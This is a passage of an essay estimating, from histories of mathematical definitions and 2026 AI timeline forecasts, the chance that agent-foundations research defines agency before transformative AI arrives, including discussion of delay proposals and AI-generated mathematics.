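The main theoretical advance came in 2023, when natural latents removed the need for infinitely large systems and allowed approximation. Wentworth and Lorell then spent three to four months trying to turn the theory into an image editor. They hoped it would let users change one natural feature of a picture, for instance by moving one person's head. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) calls the project "a pretty major mistake", because it did not work well and taught them little.

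In the same update, Wentworth withdrew the main forecast. He had largely given up hope that the field would soon acquire a paradigm, and he put the chance of a good outcome "definitely below 50%". He and Lorell estimated that they would have to become three to four times as productive to be on track. He thought this was difficult but possible, since working with Lorell had already tripled his output.

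The three years he had allowed for the core concepts also ended in December 2024. By then he had a theory of concepts, called natural latents, but no definition of an agent. In his latest full statement, from 31 December 2025, he called natural latents "a major foothold" and the search for the next one "wide open, very exploratory". He said the theory identifies which information a high-level description must contain, but not how to represent it or what laws connect the quantities. He said he understood even less about how the patterns in the world end up inside a trained network.

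Some readers doubt that the foothold is as good as Wentworth thinks. One commenter on the 2025 update, who had not followed the work closely since the summer of 2024, argued that Wentworth had gone straight from a few examples to a general theory, and that the theory therefore lumps together things as different as a particular tree and the concept of a tree.

The 2022 forecast about neural networks put the chance at 40%, so it was not a bad forecast even though the event did not happen. The five-year forecast runs until December 2026, and Wentworth himself says it will almost certainly fail too. His mistake was to extrapolate from his rate of progress on abstraction, where each result suggested the next, to a problem whose later steps he could not yet describe.

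### Other programmes

In 2018 the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy set out her learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to prove theorems about what an agent can learn and how well it will then act. One obstacle is that the standard theorems assume that one of the agent's hypotheses fully describes the real world, which is impossible for an agent smaller than its world. In 2020 she and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesianism, which allows incomplete hypotheses. A hypothesis might be that every second digit of a sequence is 0, with no claim about the others. Many probability distributions fit this hypothesis, and the agent chooses the action with the best expected result under the worst of them. In 2021 she extended the theory to agents that are part of the world they study, which addresses the first gap in AIXI. She has theorems but no practical algorithm, and few people can follow the mathematics.

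The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, is trying to define an explanation rather than an agent. In 2022 Christiano and two colleagues proposed a way to reason about a complicated calculation, such as a neural network, without proving anything about it. We assume that two quantities are independent until someone points out a connection, and then we revise the estimate. They listed properties that an exact version of this reasoning should have, but found no method with all of them. They hope researchers could use it to explain a network's normal behaviour and then notice when the network does something for a different reason. In 2024 ARC researchers tested ways to estimate how often small language models produce very rare outputs. Extrapolating from the network's internal activity worked better than plain random sampling, but a more sophisticated kind of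 sampling worked better than both.

Timaeus, a research group founded in 2023, applies singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible errors. Wentworth thinks something like this theory is probably necessary. A commenter on his 2025 update objected that the basic theory describes a learner that considers every possible network at once, whereas real training moves step by step from one network to a similar one.

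| Programme | Start | Main result | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent foundations at MIRI | 2013 | Logical induction (2016) | A theory of action for agents inside their world |
| Kosoy's learning theory | 2018 | Infra-Bayesianism (2020) | A practical algorithm |
| Wentworth's natural abstraction | about 2020 | Natural latents (2023) | Goals, actions and a successful application |
| ARC's heuristic explanations | 2022 | A list of properties that estimates should have (2022) | A method that has all of them |
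| Timaeus's singular learning theory | 2023 | A measure of a network's effective complexity | A link to what the network represents |

Most of these programmes produced their main result within about three years of starting, but none has yet led to a definition of an agent that researchers in the other programmes accept. The results also concern different parts of the problem, so they can't corroborate one another as Church's, Turing's and Post's definitions of computability did.

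Newer funding is going to broader efforts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reports that researchers from Timaeus and the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute have formed a nonprofit called Sequent to pursue a range of neglected research. Its founding post, which the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)* (2026) carried in June, has a section headed "Alignment is not on track" and sets a target of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Wentworth's topic is much smaller. An online review of alignment research, in its entry on *Natural abstractions*, estimates that one to ten people work on it full time.

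### Can the answer come suddenly?

One commenter on MIRI's January 2024 announcement thought the organisation had given up too soon. The commenter believed that researchers could solve alignment, or at least become much less confused, within ten years and perhaps much sooner. In the commenter's view, only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists similarly spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they supposed light travelled through, because they took absolute rest for granted. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never gave up that assumption. The commenter wrote that a discoverer seems to outsiders to be doing something strange until the work appears and everyone understands, and gave as examples Einstein's miracle year, Newton's year of wonders and Darwin's *Origin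 of Species*.

Newton and Darwin are not good examples for this purpose, because both had sudden insights and made great discoveries while leaving their central concept vague. Newton's tract of 1666 contained the first working method of calculus, but a sound definition took another 206 years. Darwin thought of natural selection in 1838, but in the book he published in 1859 he declined to define "species", and biologists still use several incompatible definitions of the word.

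Einstein's definition of simultaneity is a much better example. In 1898 Poincaré asked in print what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time. Einstein answered in 1905 with an exact rule for synchronising clocks by light signals, and physicists adopted it. The short interval was therefore seven years, about the same as for computability. In both cases someone had asked a precise question about a single concept, and one person's analysis settled it.

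In the four histories, the last step was sometimes quick. Turing needed about a year after he heard Newman's lecture, and Kolmogorov wrote his book in a few months. But Dedekind left his 1858 definition of the real numbers unpublished for 14 years, and Post left his analysis of computation unpublished for longer, so someone may already have written down most of the right definition of agency.

But an answer that comes suddenly may still be far off. If the completion rate is constant, success arrives without warning, so the commenter's examples are compatible with a 1% chance of success each year. They do weaken MIRI's inference from slow progress to hopelessness, because there was little outward sign of Turing's paper a year before it appeared.

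The small number of people working on agency is a better argument for optimism, since progress might speed up if more people tried different approaches. Even so, the effort is not small by historical standards. If ten people have spent half their time on agency since 2014, the total is 60 researcher-years, slightly more than the rough estimate for the foundations of calculus after 1784 and about twice the estimate for computability.

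## The chance of finishing before transformative AI

The four histories and the lists of conjectures suggest that a vague concept has about a 1% chance each year of getting an accepted definition. The chance that agency gets one in time depends on how many years remain before transformative AI, and several forecasters sharply shortened their estimates in November 2026.

### What the forecasts date

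Forecasters use the word "timelines" for the wait until any of several events. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), lists some of them. One is the arrival of a system with particular abilities, another is the moment when AI takes over AI research, and a third is the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These could be years apart, so a median date means little until we know which event it belongs to. The recent forecasts are about five events:

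- An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A superhuman AI researcher is roughly one good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could do all white-collar work.
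- AGI is a looser term than these, because forecasters disagree about the details.
- Superintelligence is far more capable than people.

The first three definitions come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group reported that its forecasts had shortened only slightly.

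On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published the results of an 11-week investigation by four of its researchers inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development at Anthropic, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, and that AI was the main reason.

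Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive model from their group, the AI Futures Project, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. They all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

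They reached the new date by several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" along a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the growth in how much people say AI adds to their work gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

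Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if development continues at its present pace (HeadTopics' Japanese report *One-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). In December 2025 he said it was five to ten years away.

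### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Most readers cannot check the evidence behind METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted the most important parts, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish said were proprietary and could have helped competitors. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters are moving in the right direction but some have gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

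In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam doubts that benchmark scores are a good guide to how AI does on real work. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how often AI completes their own staff's tasks. AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments by Naam, and about nine minutes at Google. The lengths projected from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam acknowledges that such a gap can close quickly when lengths keep doubling, so his case depends more on the finding that the length at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections imply. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

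Recent experience is a reason not to expect slow progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Events they predicted within six months took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. If the same were true of Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, AGI would take two to nine years, although Todd's range comes from much shorter forecasts.

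Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher, argued for a much longer timeline in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* in 2023. He thinks AGI depends on combining significant ideas about intelligence, some of which people probably lack, and that a few exceptional thinkers will have to find the missing ones, often one after another. He gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance within 10 to 15 years and put his median at around 2075, but said he had almost no idea how much understanding was missing.

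Much of the essay answers arguments for earlier dates. Carl Shulman had argued that the yearly chance of AGI is unusually high now because companies are increasing the computing power they use four times as fast as in most of the history of AI, and so are quickly trying the amounts that might be enough. Benson-Tilsen replied that this argument holds only if companies are increasing everything AGI needs. The essay argued that the number of exceptional thinkers working on intelligence is growing much more slowly, and that adding people does little to speed up insights that depend on one another.

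He also doubted that AGI needs only one or two more ingredients. Self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself, is less like the evolution of human intelligence than it sounds, because the competition among our ancestors was far richer than a board game. The same doubt applies to Hassabis's forecast of AGI within three years, since he names learning from experience, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems.

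If METR is right, existing methods are improving faster than before, which is some evidence that they lack nothing essential. But METR's finding is about scores on well-specified tests. Benson-Tilsen argued that language models do well on short tasks with clear scoring and plenty of data, and that this success is little evidence of deeper understanding. If a person says sensible things about an abstract branch of mathematics, they can usually recognise its structures in new settings, but he thinks we can't infer the same about a language model. METR's finding is therefore compatible with his view, though his view would be much less plausible if AI systems began to form useful new concepts without help.

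His date is also for AGI, by which he means a system that, like humanity, works out how to work things out and uses the results to change the world. He allowed that AI could be transformative without being AGI in this sense, for instance by finding a way to build things atom by atom, so someone who accepts his argument should expect transformative AI somewhat before 2075.

### A race between two waits

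Suppose that an accepted definition of agency has a constant chance r of arriving each year, and that transformative AI has a constant chance a. If the median wait for AI is M years, then e^(−aM) = 1/2, so a = 0.693/M. Now consider any short stretch of time that begins with neither of them here. The definition's chance of arriving in it is proportional to r, and AI's is proportional to a. So if one of them does arrive, it is the definition with probability r/(r + a). Since this holds for every such stretch, it also gives the chance for the whole race:

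P(definition first) = r / (r + a)

If the median time to transformative AI is three years, a is 0.693/3, or 0.231 per year. If r is 0.023, the rate from the four short intervals, the chance of finishing first is 0.023/(0.023 + 0.231), or 9%.

The next table applies the formula to the forecasts, counting from the end of 2026, with completion rates of 2.3% from the short intervals, 1% after allowing for unfinished cases, and 0.4% from the long intervals. The 2032 date comes from a poll that MIRI took of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, in which the median forecast for AGI was nine years away. The poll used the definition of AGI from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The 2050 row is included for comparison and isn't based on a forecast.

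| Event and median date | Median wait | r = 2.3% | r = 1% | r = 0.4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman AI researcher, end of 2027 at the latest (Lifland and colleagues) | 1 year | 3% | 1% | under 1% |
| Superintelligence, one chance in three within a year (Christiano) | 1.7 years | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| AGI, 2029 at the latest (Hassabis) | 3 years | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| AGI, 2032 (MIRI's poll) | 6 years | 17% | 8% | 3% |
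| Comparison date, 2050 | 24 years | 44% | 26% | 12% |
| AGI, 2075 (Benson-Tilsen) | 49 years | 62% | 41% | 22% |

The uncertainty about the completion rate hardly matters if transformative AI is a year or two away. Even the highest rate consistent with the four short intervals, 5.1% a year, gives only a 7% chance of finishing first if the median time to transformative AI is one year. With decades to go, the completion rate matters a great deal.

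The odds in the last row are close to even because a median of 49 years gives AGI a 1.4% chance of arriving each year, similar to the 1% for definitions. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI requires new concepts, and his guess gives it about the same yearly chance as finding such a concept has had in the past.

Someone who is unsure which forecast to believe should average the chances, not the dates. Suppose she gives 90% weight to a median of one year and 10% to a median of 49 years. With r at 1%, her chance that the definition comes first is

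0.9 × 1.4% + 0.1 × 41% ≈ 5.4%

Three quarters of that comes from the scenario she thinks unlikely.

The chance also depends on which event sets the deadline. Lifland and colleagues treat the arrival of the superhuman researcher as the critical event, because a company could use it to build its successors, and if its goals were wrong, people would be in a very bad position from then on. On that view, a theory that arrives after the superhuman researcher but before AI transforms the economy is too late. People who expect the systems of that period to remain under control can use a later deadline.

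### What the formula leaves out

A definition is useful only after people have learned to apply it. If that takes d years, the definition has to arrive at least d years before AI, and the chance becomes

P(definition in time) = (1/2)^(d/M) × r / (r + a)

The extra factor is the chance that AI takes longer than d years. Wentworth once allowed five years for turning a theory of agency into something that works. With d at five years and r at 1%, the chance of finishing falls from 4% to 1.3% if the median time to AI is three years, and from 8% to 4.5% if it is six. If the median is one year, the chance falls below one in 2,000. Even six months of engineering would cut the chance for a one-year median by about 30%. The chance in Benson-Tilsen's race barely changes, from 41% to 39%.

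Five years may be optimistic, since even in the fastest of the four histories, general adoption came about 14 years after Turing's paper. But no one was in a hurry then, and an engineer could use a theory long before it appeared in textbooks.

The constant rate also assumes that only one step is missing, but probability could be made precise only after measure theory was developed. Benson-Tilsen suggested modelling AGI as a wait of several steps, and the same could apply to agency. Suppose that agency needs two successive discoveries, each with a 2% chance per year once people can work on it. The average wait is still 100 years, as it is for a single step at 1%. But both discoveries now have to come before transformative AI, so the chance is (0.02/(0.02 + a))². If the median wait for transformative AI is three years, that is 0.6% instead of 4%, and if it is 49 years, 34% instead of 41%. Wentworth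 describes his search for the next foothold as wide open, which suggests that more than one step remains, so the table's figures for short waits are probably too high.

Partial progress is a reason for more optimism, because the formula counts everything short of an accepted definition as failure. Mathematicians used calculus successfully for two centuries without one. A theory that covers only some kinds of AI system, or that shows a bad plan is confused, could help even if it never appeared in a textbook. Nobody knows how to estimate the yearly chance of such a result. It must be higher than the chance of a complete definition, but no partial result about agency has yet changed how companies train their systems in any documented way.

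The formula also treats the two waits as independent, but they are probably linked. Benson-Tilsen's examples of ideas that AGI builds on include probability distributions and universal computation, both of which received exact treatments in the 1930s. If he is right, an exact theory of agency might be one of the missing ideas, and publishing it could bring AGI closer. If AI comes soon, though, it will come mostly from methods found without a theory of agency. AI that speeds up mathematical research could also link the two waits, by raising r at the same time as a.

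### Buying time

All of these chances would rise if transformative AI came later. The mildest proposal for delaying it is for companies to slow ("pace") their work without stopping it. Lifland and colleagues want at least this, though they would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano, speaking for himself, not OpenAI, called on the companies to halt some of their work on capabilities until they have made it safe.

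When transformative AI is close, doubling the median wait for it roughly doubles the chance that the definition comes first. With r at 1%, stretching the median from one year to two raises the chance from 1.4% to 2.8%, and stretching it to ten years raises it to 13%. Halving the pace of AI development would therefore help agent foundations very little, even though it would be a great change for the companies.

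The AI Futures Project has published a more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario, which the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026):

1. Governments buy time by preventing AI from improving itself at a runaway pace.
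2. Companies publish how they train their systems.
3. Many companies and countries get access to advanced AI, so that none has a monopoly.
4. Everything remains reversible enough that, if the deal collapses, the race resumes roughly where it stopped.

If transformative AI arrives at a fixed date t years from now, the chance of success before then is 1 − e^(−rt). With r at 1%, the chance of an accepted definition is 4% by 2030 and 13% by 2040. With r at 2.3%, the chances are 9% and 28%, and with r at 0.4% they are 2% and 5%. If people need five years to apply the theory, it has to arrive by 2035 to be ready by 2040, which reduces the chance at r = 1% from 13% to 9%. To be ready for superintelligence in 2030, it would have had to arrive by 2025.

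Plan A puts the chance that something like it will happen at 5% to 20%. If the chance of finding a definition is 1% a year, the plan's ten extra years would add nine percentage points to the chance of finding one in time. Multiplied by the chance that the plan happens, that gain is about half a point to two points. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the alignment research. He hopes the extra years would produce trustworthy AI researchers who could finish the work.

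MIRI wants governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, with no end date, until people understand such systems far better and can keep them out of the wrong hands. If governments will not agree to that yet, it wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to impose a halt later. MIRI considered such efforts very unlikely to succeed but thought every other plan it knew of was less likely still. If the halt held, there would be no deadline for defining agency, and the question would be how long the work took. The median wait is 0.693/r years, where r is the yearly rate of finishing. That is 30 years at 2.3% a year, 69 years at 1% and 173 years at 0.4%, so a halt that lasted until agency had an accepted definition could easily continue after the people who signed it had died.

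Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should first find ways to make people more intelligent and then let those people solve alignment, rather than spend that time on alignment research as people do it now. We can't estimate from the four histories how much their approach would raise the completion rate.

### Objections to delay

Critics of Plan A doubt that governments could hold AI back by controlling computing power. One commenter on the announcement expects researchers to discover and publish a learning method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, after which limits on large data centres would achieve little. The commenter would restrict the sharing of research instead, which is nearly the opposite of the plan's second principle. Others replied that Plan A does try to slow the search for better algorithms, and that about 90% of progress on algorithms needs large amounts of computing.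 Secrecy is also dangerous, because if only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient method, either could run it without the other noticing.

The governments might also cheat on the limits themselves. Kokotajlo says that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

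A collapse of the deal worries him more. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so companies that resumed racing might have ten or even a hundred times as much, and the race would end sooner. Plan A therefore requires that, if the deal breaks down, countries destroy the data centres they have built since it began. It is doubtful that a government would do that when it most feared its rival. But even if the deal collapsed after ten years, theorists would have had those ten years to work, which would give them about a 10% chance of finishing at a completion rate of 1% a year. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if something like Plan A happens, and defends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

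All the estimates of whether AI development will be delayed deserve less trust than the forecasts of AI's abilities. Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who predicted technical progress well have a much weaker record on politics. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, got most of the technology right and most of the politics wrong. The 5% to 20% estimate for Plan A is a forecast about politics. Every early date also depends on such a forecast, because it assumes that nobody will slow development down.

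Limits on computing power would slow the companies but not the theorists, because, as the commenter who wanted to restrict publication noted, the kind of research MIRI and Wentworth do uses almost none. But a delay would not by itself add theorists. If the equivalent of five people continue to work full time on agency, the 14 years to 2040 will add 70 researcher-years to the 60 or so since 2014, slightly more than doubling the total. If Davidson's assumption about diminishing returns is right, each doubling has the same chance of success. The last doubling, from 30 researcher-years to 60, took from 2020 to 2026 and did not produce an accepted definition.

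## Whether AI systems could shorten the wait

The completion rates in the last two sections come from periods when only people worked on definitions. The strongest reason to distrust these rates as a guide to agency is that AI systems now solve open problems in mathematics, sometimes within days. If AI systems could find definitions as quickly, we could learn little from the histories of limits and probability about how long it will take to make agency precise.

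### What AI systems have proved

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measures this ability with 68 conjectures. Bloom, who runs the online list of Erdős problems, chose ones that he considered among the most interesting and difficult still open in August 2026. An AI system gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

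They tried five AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the conjectures and the other models resolved none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. These scores may understate Astra's ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites another Erdős conjecture, which an OpenAI model had settled in 18 pages. The Lean version runs to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof uses.

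One of Astra's five solutions settled a question that Erdős first asked in 1931, about sets of positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on form such a set, and if there are n of them, the largest is half of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found other such sets whose largest member was only about 0.22 of 2ⁿ, but Erdős conjectured that the largest member could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a large enough set whose largest member is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

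People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). At the 0.6% a year that AI Impacts found for famous conjectures, a list of that size would yield one solution every two and a half years, so the historical rate is clearly out of date for proving things.

Many of the 17 solutions came from a single release. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not yet made public, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems after finding that its scores on existing mathematics benchmarks had levelled off near the top. Most results took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive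 public service. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so these numbers don't show how often the model succeeded.

Mathematicians have checked only part of the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated one paper's argument and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the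 rest to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

A proof in Lean doesn't remove all doubt either. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Its model found the solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 translating it into Lean and verifying it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not match the proof in the accompanying paper, according to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026). Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, but seven weeks after publication, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument.

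### Proving and defining

A proof has to start from an exact statement, and somebody has to choose the definitions in it. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier project in which an AI agent tackled 353 statements of Erdős problems. One of them was about the density of a set, which is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. This share, counted up to n, may settle on one value as n grows, or it may rise and fall forever. We can define density as the value the share settles on, if there is one, or as the highest or the lowest level to which it keeps returning. The agent disproved Erdős's statement for the first definition and proved it for the second. The third case remains open, and resolving it would not determine which definition Erdős meant.

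The four histories involved both kinds of work, but choosing definitions took most of the time:

- **Calculus.** An AI system like Astra might have found Abel's exception to Cauchy's theorem in days instead of five years, and perhaps the corrected statement soon afterwards. It would have been less help in the preceding century, when d'Alembert had a definition of the limit and nobody was trying to prove much with it.
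- **Probability.** Faster proofs would have helped here more than elsewhere. They might have closed the gaps in Borel's argument and produced Nikodym's theorem sooner, but they would not have supplied the idea of starting from axioms.
- **Computability.** Church had a correct definition by 1934. The proofs that the rival definitions agree followed within about two years, and an AI system could probably have found them in hours. But what convinced Gödel was Turing's description of a clerk, and no proof checker could have confirmed that it was right.
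- **Causation.** An AI system that searched for counterexamples could have considerably shortened the 14 years between Halpern and Pearl's first definition of an actual cause and the 2015 version. It would not have given Halpern the argument he lacked for preferring one version to another.

AI systems that only prove things could still speed up the search for a definition, since they can quickly show what follows from each candidate and where it fails. They would help less with finding candidates or choosing between those that remain.

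Some new concepts do emerge from attempts to solve a single problem, and *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that much of what AI has contributed to mathematics is of this kind. The paper contrasts it with the invention of group theory. By 1824 Abel had shown that no general formula solves every equation of the fifth degree. Some of these equations are still easy to solve. The solution of x⁵ = 2 is a fifth root, while no combination of roots and arithmetic solves x⁵ − x − 1 = 0. More examples would not have explained the difference. Évariste Galois explained it around 1830 by studying the ways of exchanging an equation's solutions that preserve every algebraic relation between them. These exchanges form what mathematicians now call a group, a new kind of object. Astra's answer to the 1931 problem,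 by contrast, was a new example of a kind of set Erdős had already described.

An exact concept of agency would probably have to be more like the mathematical concept of a group. Researchers have many examples of systems that seem to pursue goals, but no way of describing these systems that makes clear what they have in common.

### Has an AI system found a definition that people use?

There is no clear case so far of an AI system shortening the wait. The most direct search is *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which looked for new mathematical devices in 38 families of results from OpenAI's October release. In a separate reading of each family, an AI picked out up to three candidates, traced each through its proof and looked for similar devices in the literature. A later review corrected the mathematics but did not repeat every search, so the judgements of novelty rest mainly on the AI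 readings. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) has a similar weakness. It tested models on randomly chosen conjectures and graded their counterexamples on a four-step scale from "off-the-shelf" to "genuinely novel", but the grader was a fresh copy of the model that had produced the counterexample.

Even a reliable grader could only establish that a concept is new, and finding out whether it is any good usually takes years. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) proposes that a discovered concept should either help solve an open problem or open up many new directions, so that people keep using it. This is a reasonable test, close to what Carnap meant by fruitfulness, but nobody has turned it into an experiment. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), from the First Proof project, which tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not published,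 states that finding the right definitions is at least as important as proving conjectures, and that the project has no concrete proposal for measuring it.

*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) sets its AI system the measurable target of formulating two definitions of the Euler characteristic and relating them. For a solid such as a cube, the Euler characteristic is the number of corners minus edges plus faces, or 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A square pyramid has the same value, 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. But mathematicians have known this quantity for more than two centuries, so a system that arrives at it has not shown that it could find a concept no one has written about.

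There is one hint that AI systems may be starting to choose questions as well as answer them. Several mathematicians suggested that the model itself had posed some of the questions in OpenAI's October release, because they doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of questions that were so specialised or went against what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this.

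In the best-documented example, however, a person supplied the better concept. Astra's solution to the 1931 problem uses a sequence of matrices (square tables of numbers). While trying to understand it, Bloom reinterpreted it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) and found the argument more natural that way. He and Adamczewski describe his summaries of all five solutions as placeholders until experts write proper papers.

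None of the mathematical results described above is about agents, so they are at best indirect evidence about whether an AI system could define agency.

### More minds or faster ones

Benson-Tilsen's claim that adding people barely speeds up insights that depend on one another would apply to adding AI systems too. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he doubted that language models could supply such insights. He described their concepts as partial and fixed, able to be combined in new ways but not to change to fit new situations as human concepts do. He expected that more training of the same kind would not change this.

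He wrote that in 2023, and the results of 2026 count against some of it. He expected language models to fail to recognise new analogies beyond a certain point, one well within people's reach. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) compares public accounts of AI work on 11 problems with what mathematicians have written about the same problems, and finds that the AI accounts put more emphasis on connecting ideas from different fields. The comparison is imperfect, since a company announcing a breakthrough writes differently from a mathematician writing a journal article. The study also finds that mathematicians say more about their procedures, the limits of their results and the questions still open, which others need to build on the work.

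Benson-Tilsen's argument that the steps have to come in order is also stronger against the idea that more minds would shorten the wait than against the idea that faster minds would. If an AI system could take each step in a week instead of ten years, the order would not matter. So the argument depends on his other claim, that AI systems can't take these particular steps, and there is still little evidence for or against that claim.

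The opposing view is that theorists don't have to finish a theory, because AI systems can continue the work. Kokotajlo hopes for something like this in the extra decade that Plan A would provide. People would supply the vague concept, a list of requirements and some worked examples, and AI systems would generate candidate definitions, prove what follows from them and discard the ones that fail. ARC's work on explanations is a natural place to try this, since its researchers have listed the properties they want but have no method that satisfies them all. If this approach works, it is a reason to fund theoretical work that nobody expects to complete in time.

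Wentworth partly agrees but is pessimistic. In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, he wrote that if the reasoning models of the time could soon improve themselves without help, which he thought less likely than not, only two or three years would be left. A good outcome would then probably require handing much of alignment research to AI, and the main obstacle would be that people did not understand how to align a system much smarter than themselves. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he explained that someone has to be able to tell real progress from slop, meaning text that looks like research but is worthless. He and Lorell therefore intend to keep working on foundations until very late.

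The October release shows how hard this can be even in mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had e-mailed them to him. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the paper about one of his favourite problems. Lean can confirm that a badly written proof is valid, but nothing comparable exists for definitions. If an AI system proposes a definition of an agent and proves a theorem about all agents, Lean can check that the theorem follows, but not whether the definition covers the systems people are worried about. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that making sense of a result, which means finding the language and concepts that put a confused subject in order, can be even slower than understanding it.

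The best reply to Wentworth is that recognising a good definition is usually easier than inventing one. Turing's argument convinced Gödel, and an AI system might also produce a convincing argument for its definition. But Gödel had already spent years on the subject, and he could see at once what the argument had to rule out. If nobody understands agency that well when a good definition arrives, the definition could go unrecognised, as Bolzano's definition of continuity did.

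### What a tenfold speed-up would do

Suppose that AI makes the search for a definition ten times as fast, starting now. The rate from the four short intervals was 0.023 a year, so it becomes 0.23. If the median wait for transformative AI is three years, its own rate is 0.231 a year, and the chance that the definition comes first is

0.23 / (0.23 + 0.231) ≈ 50%

Without the speed-up, the figure was 9%. The three-year median does not need to be shorter to match, because forecasters who give such dates have generally already allowed for AI speeding up AI research.

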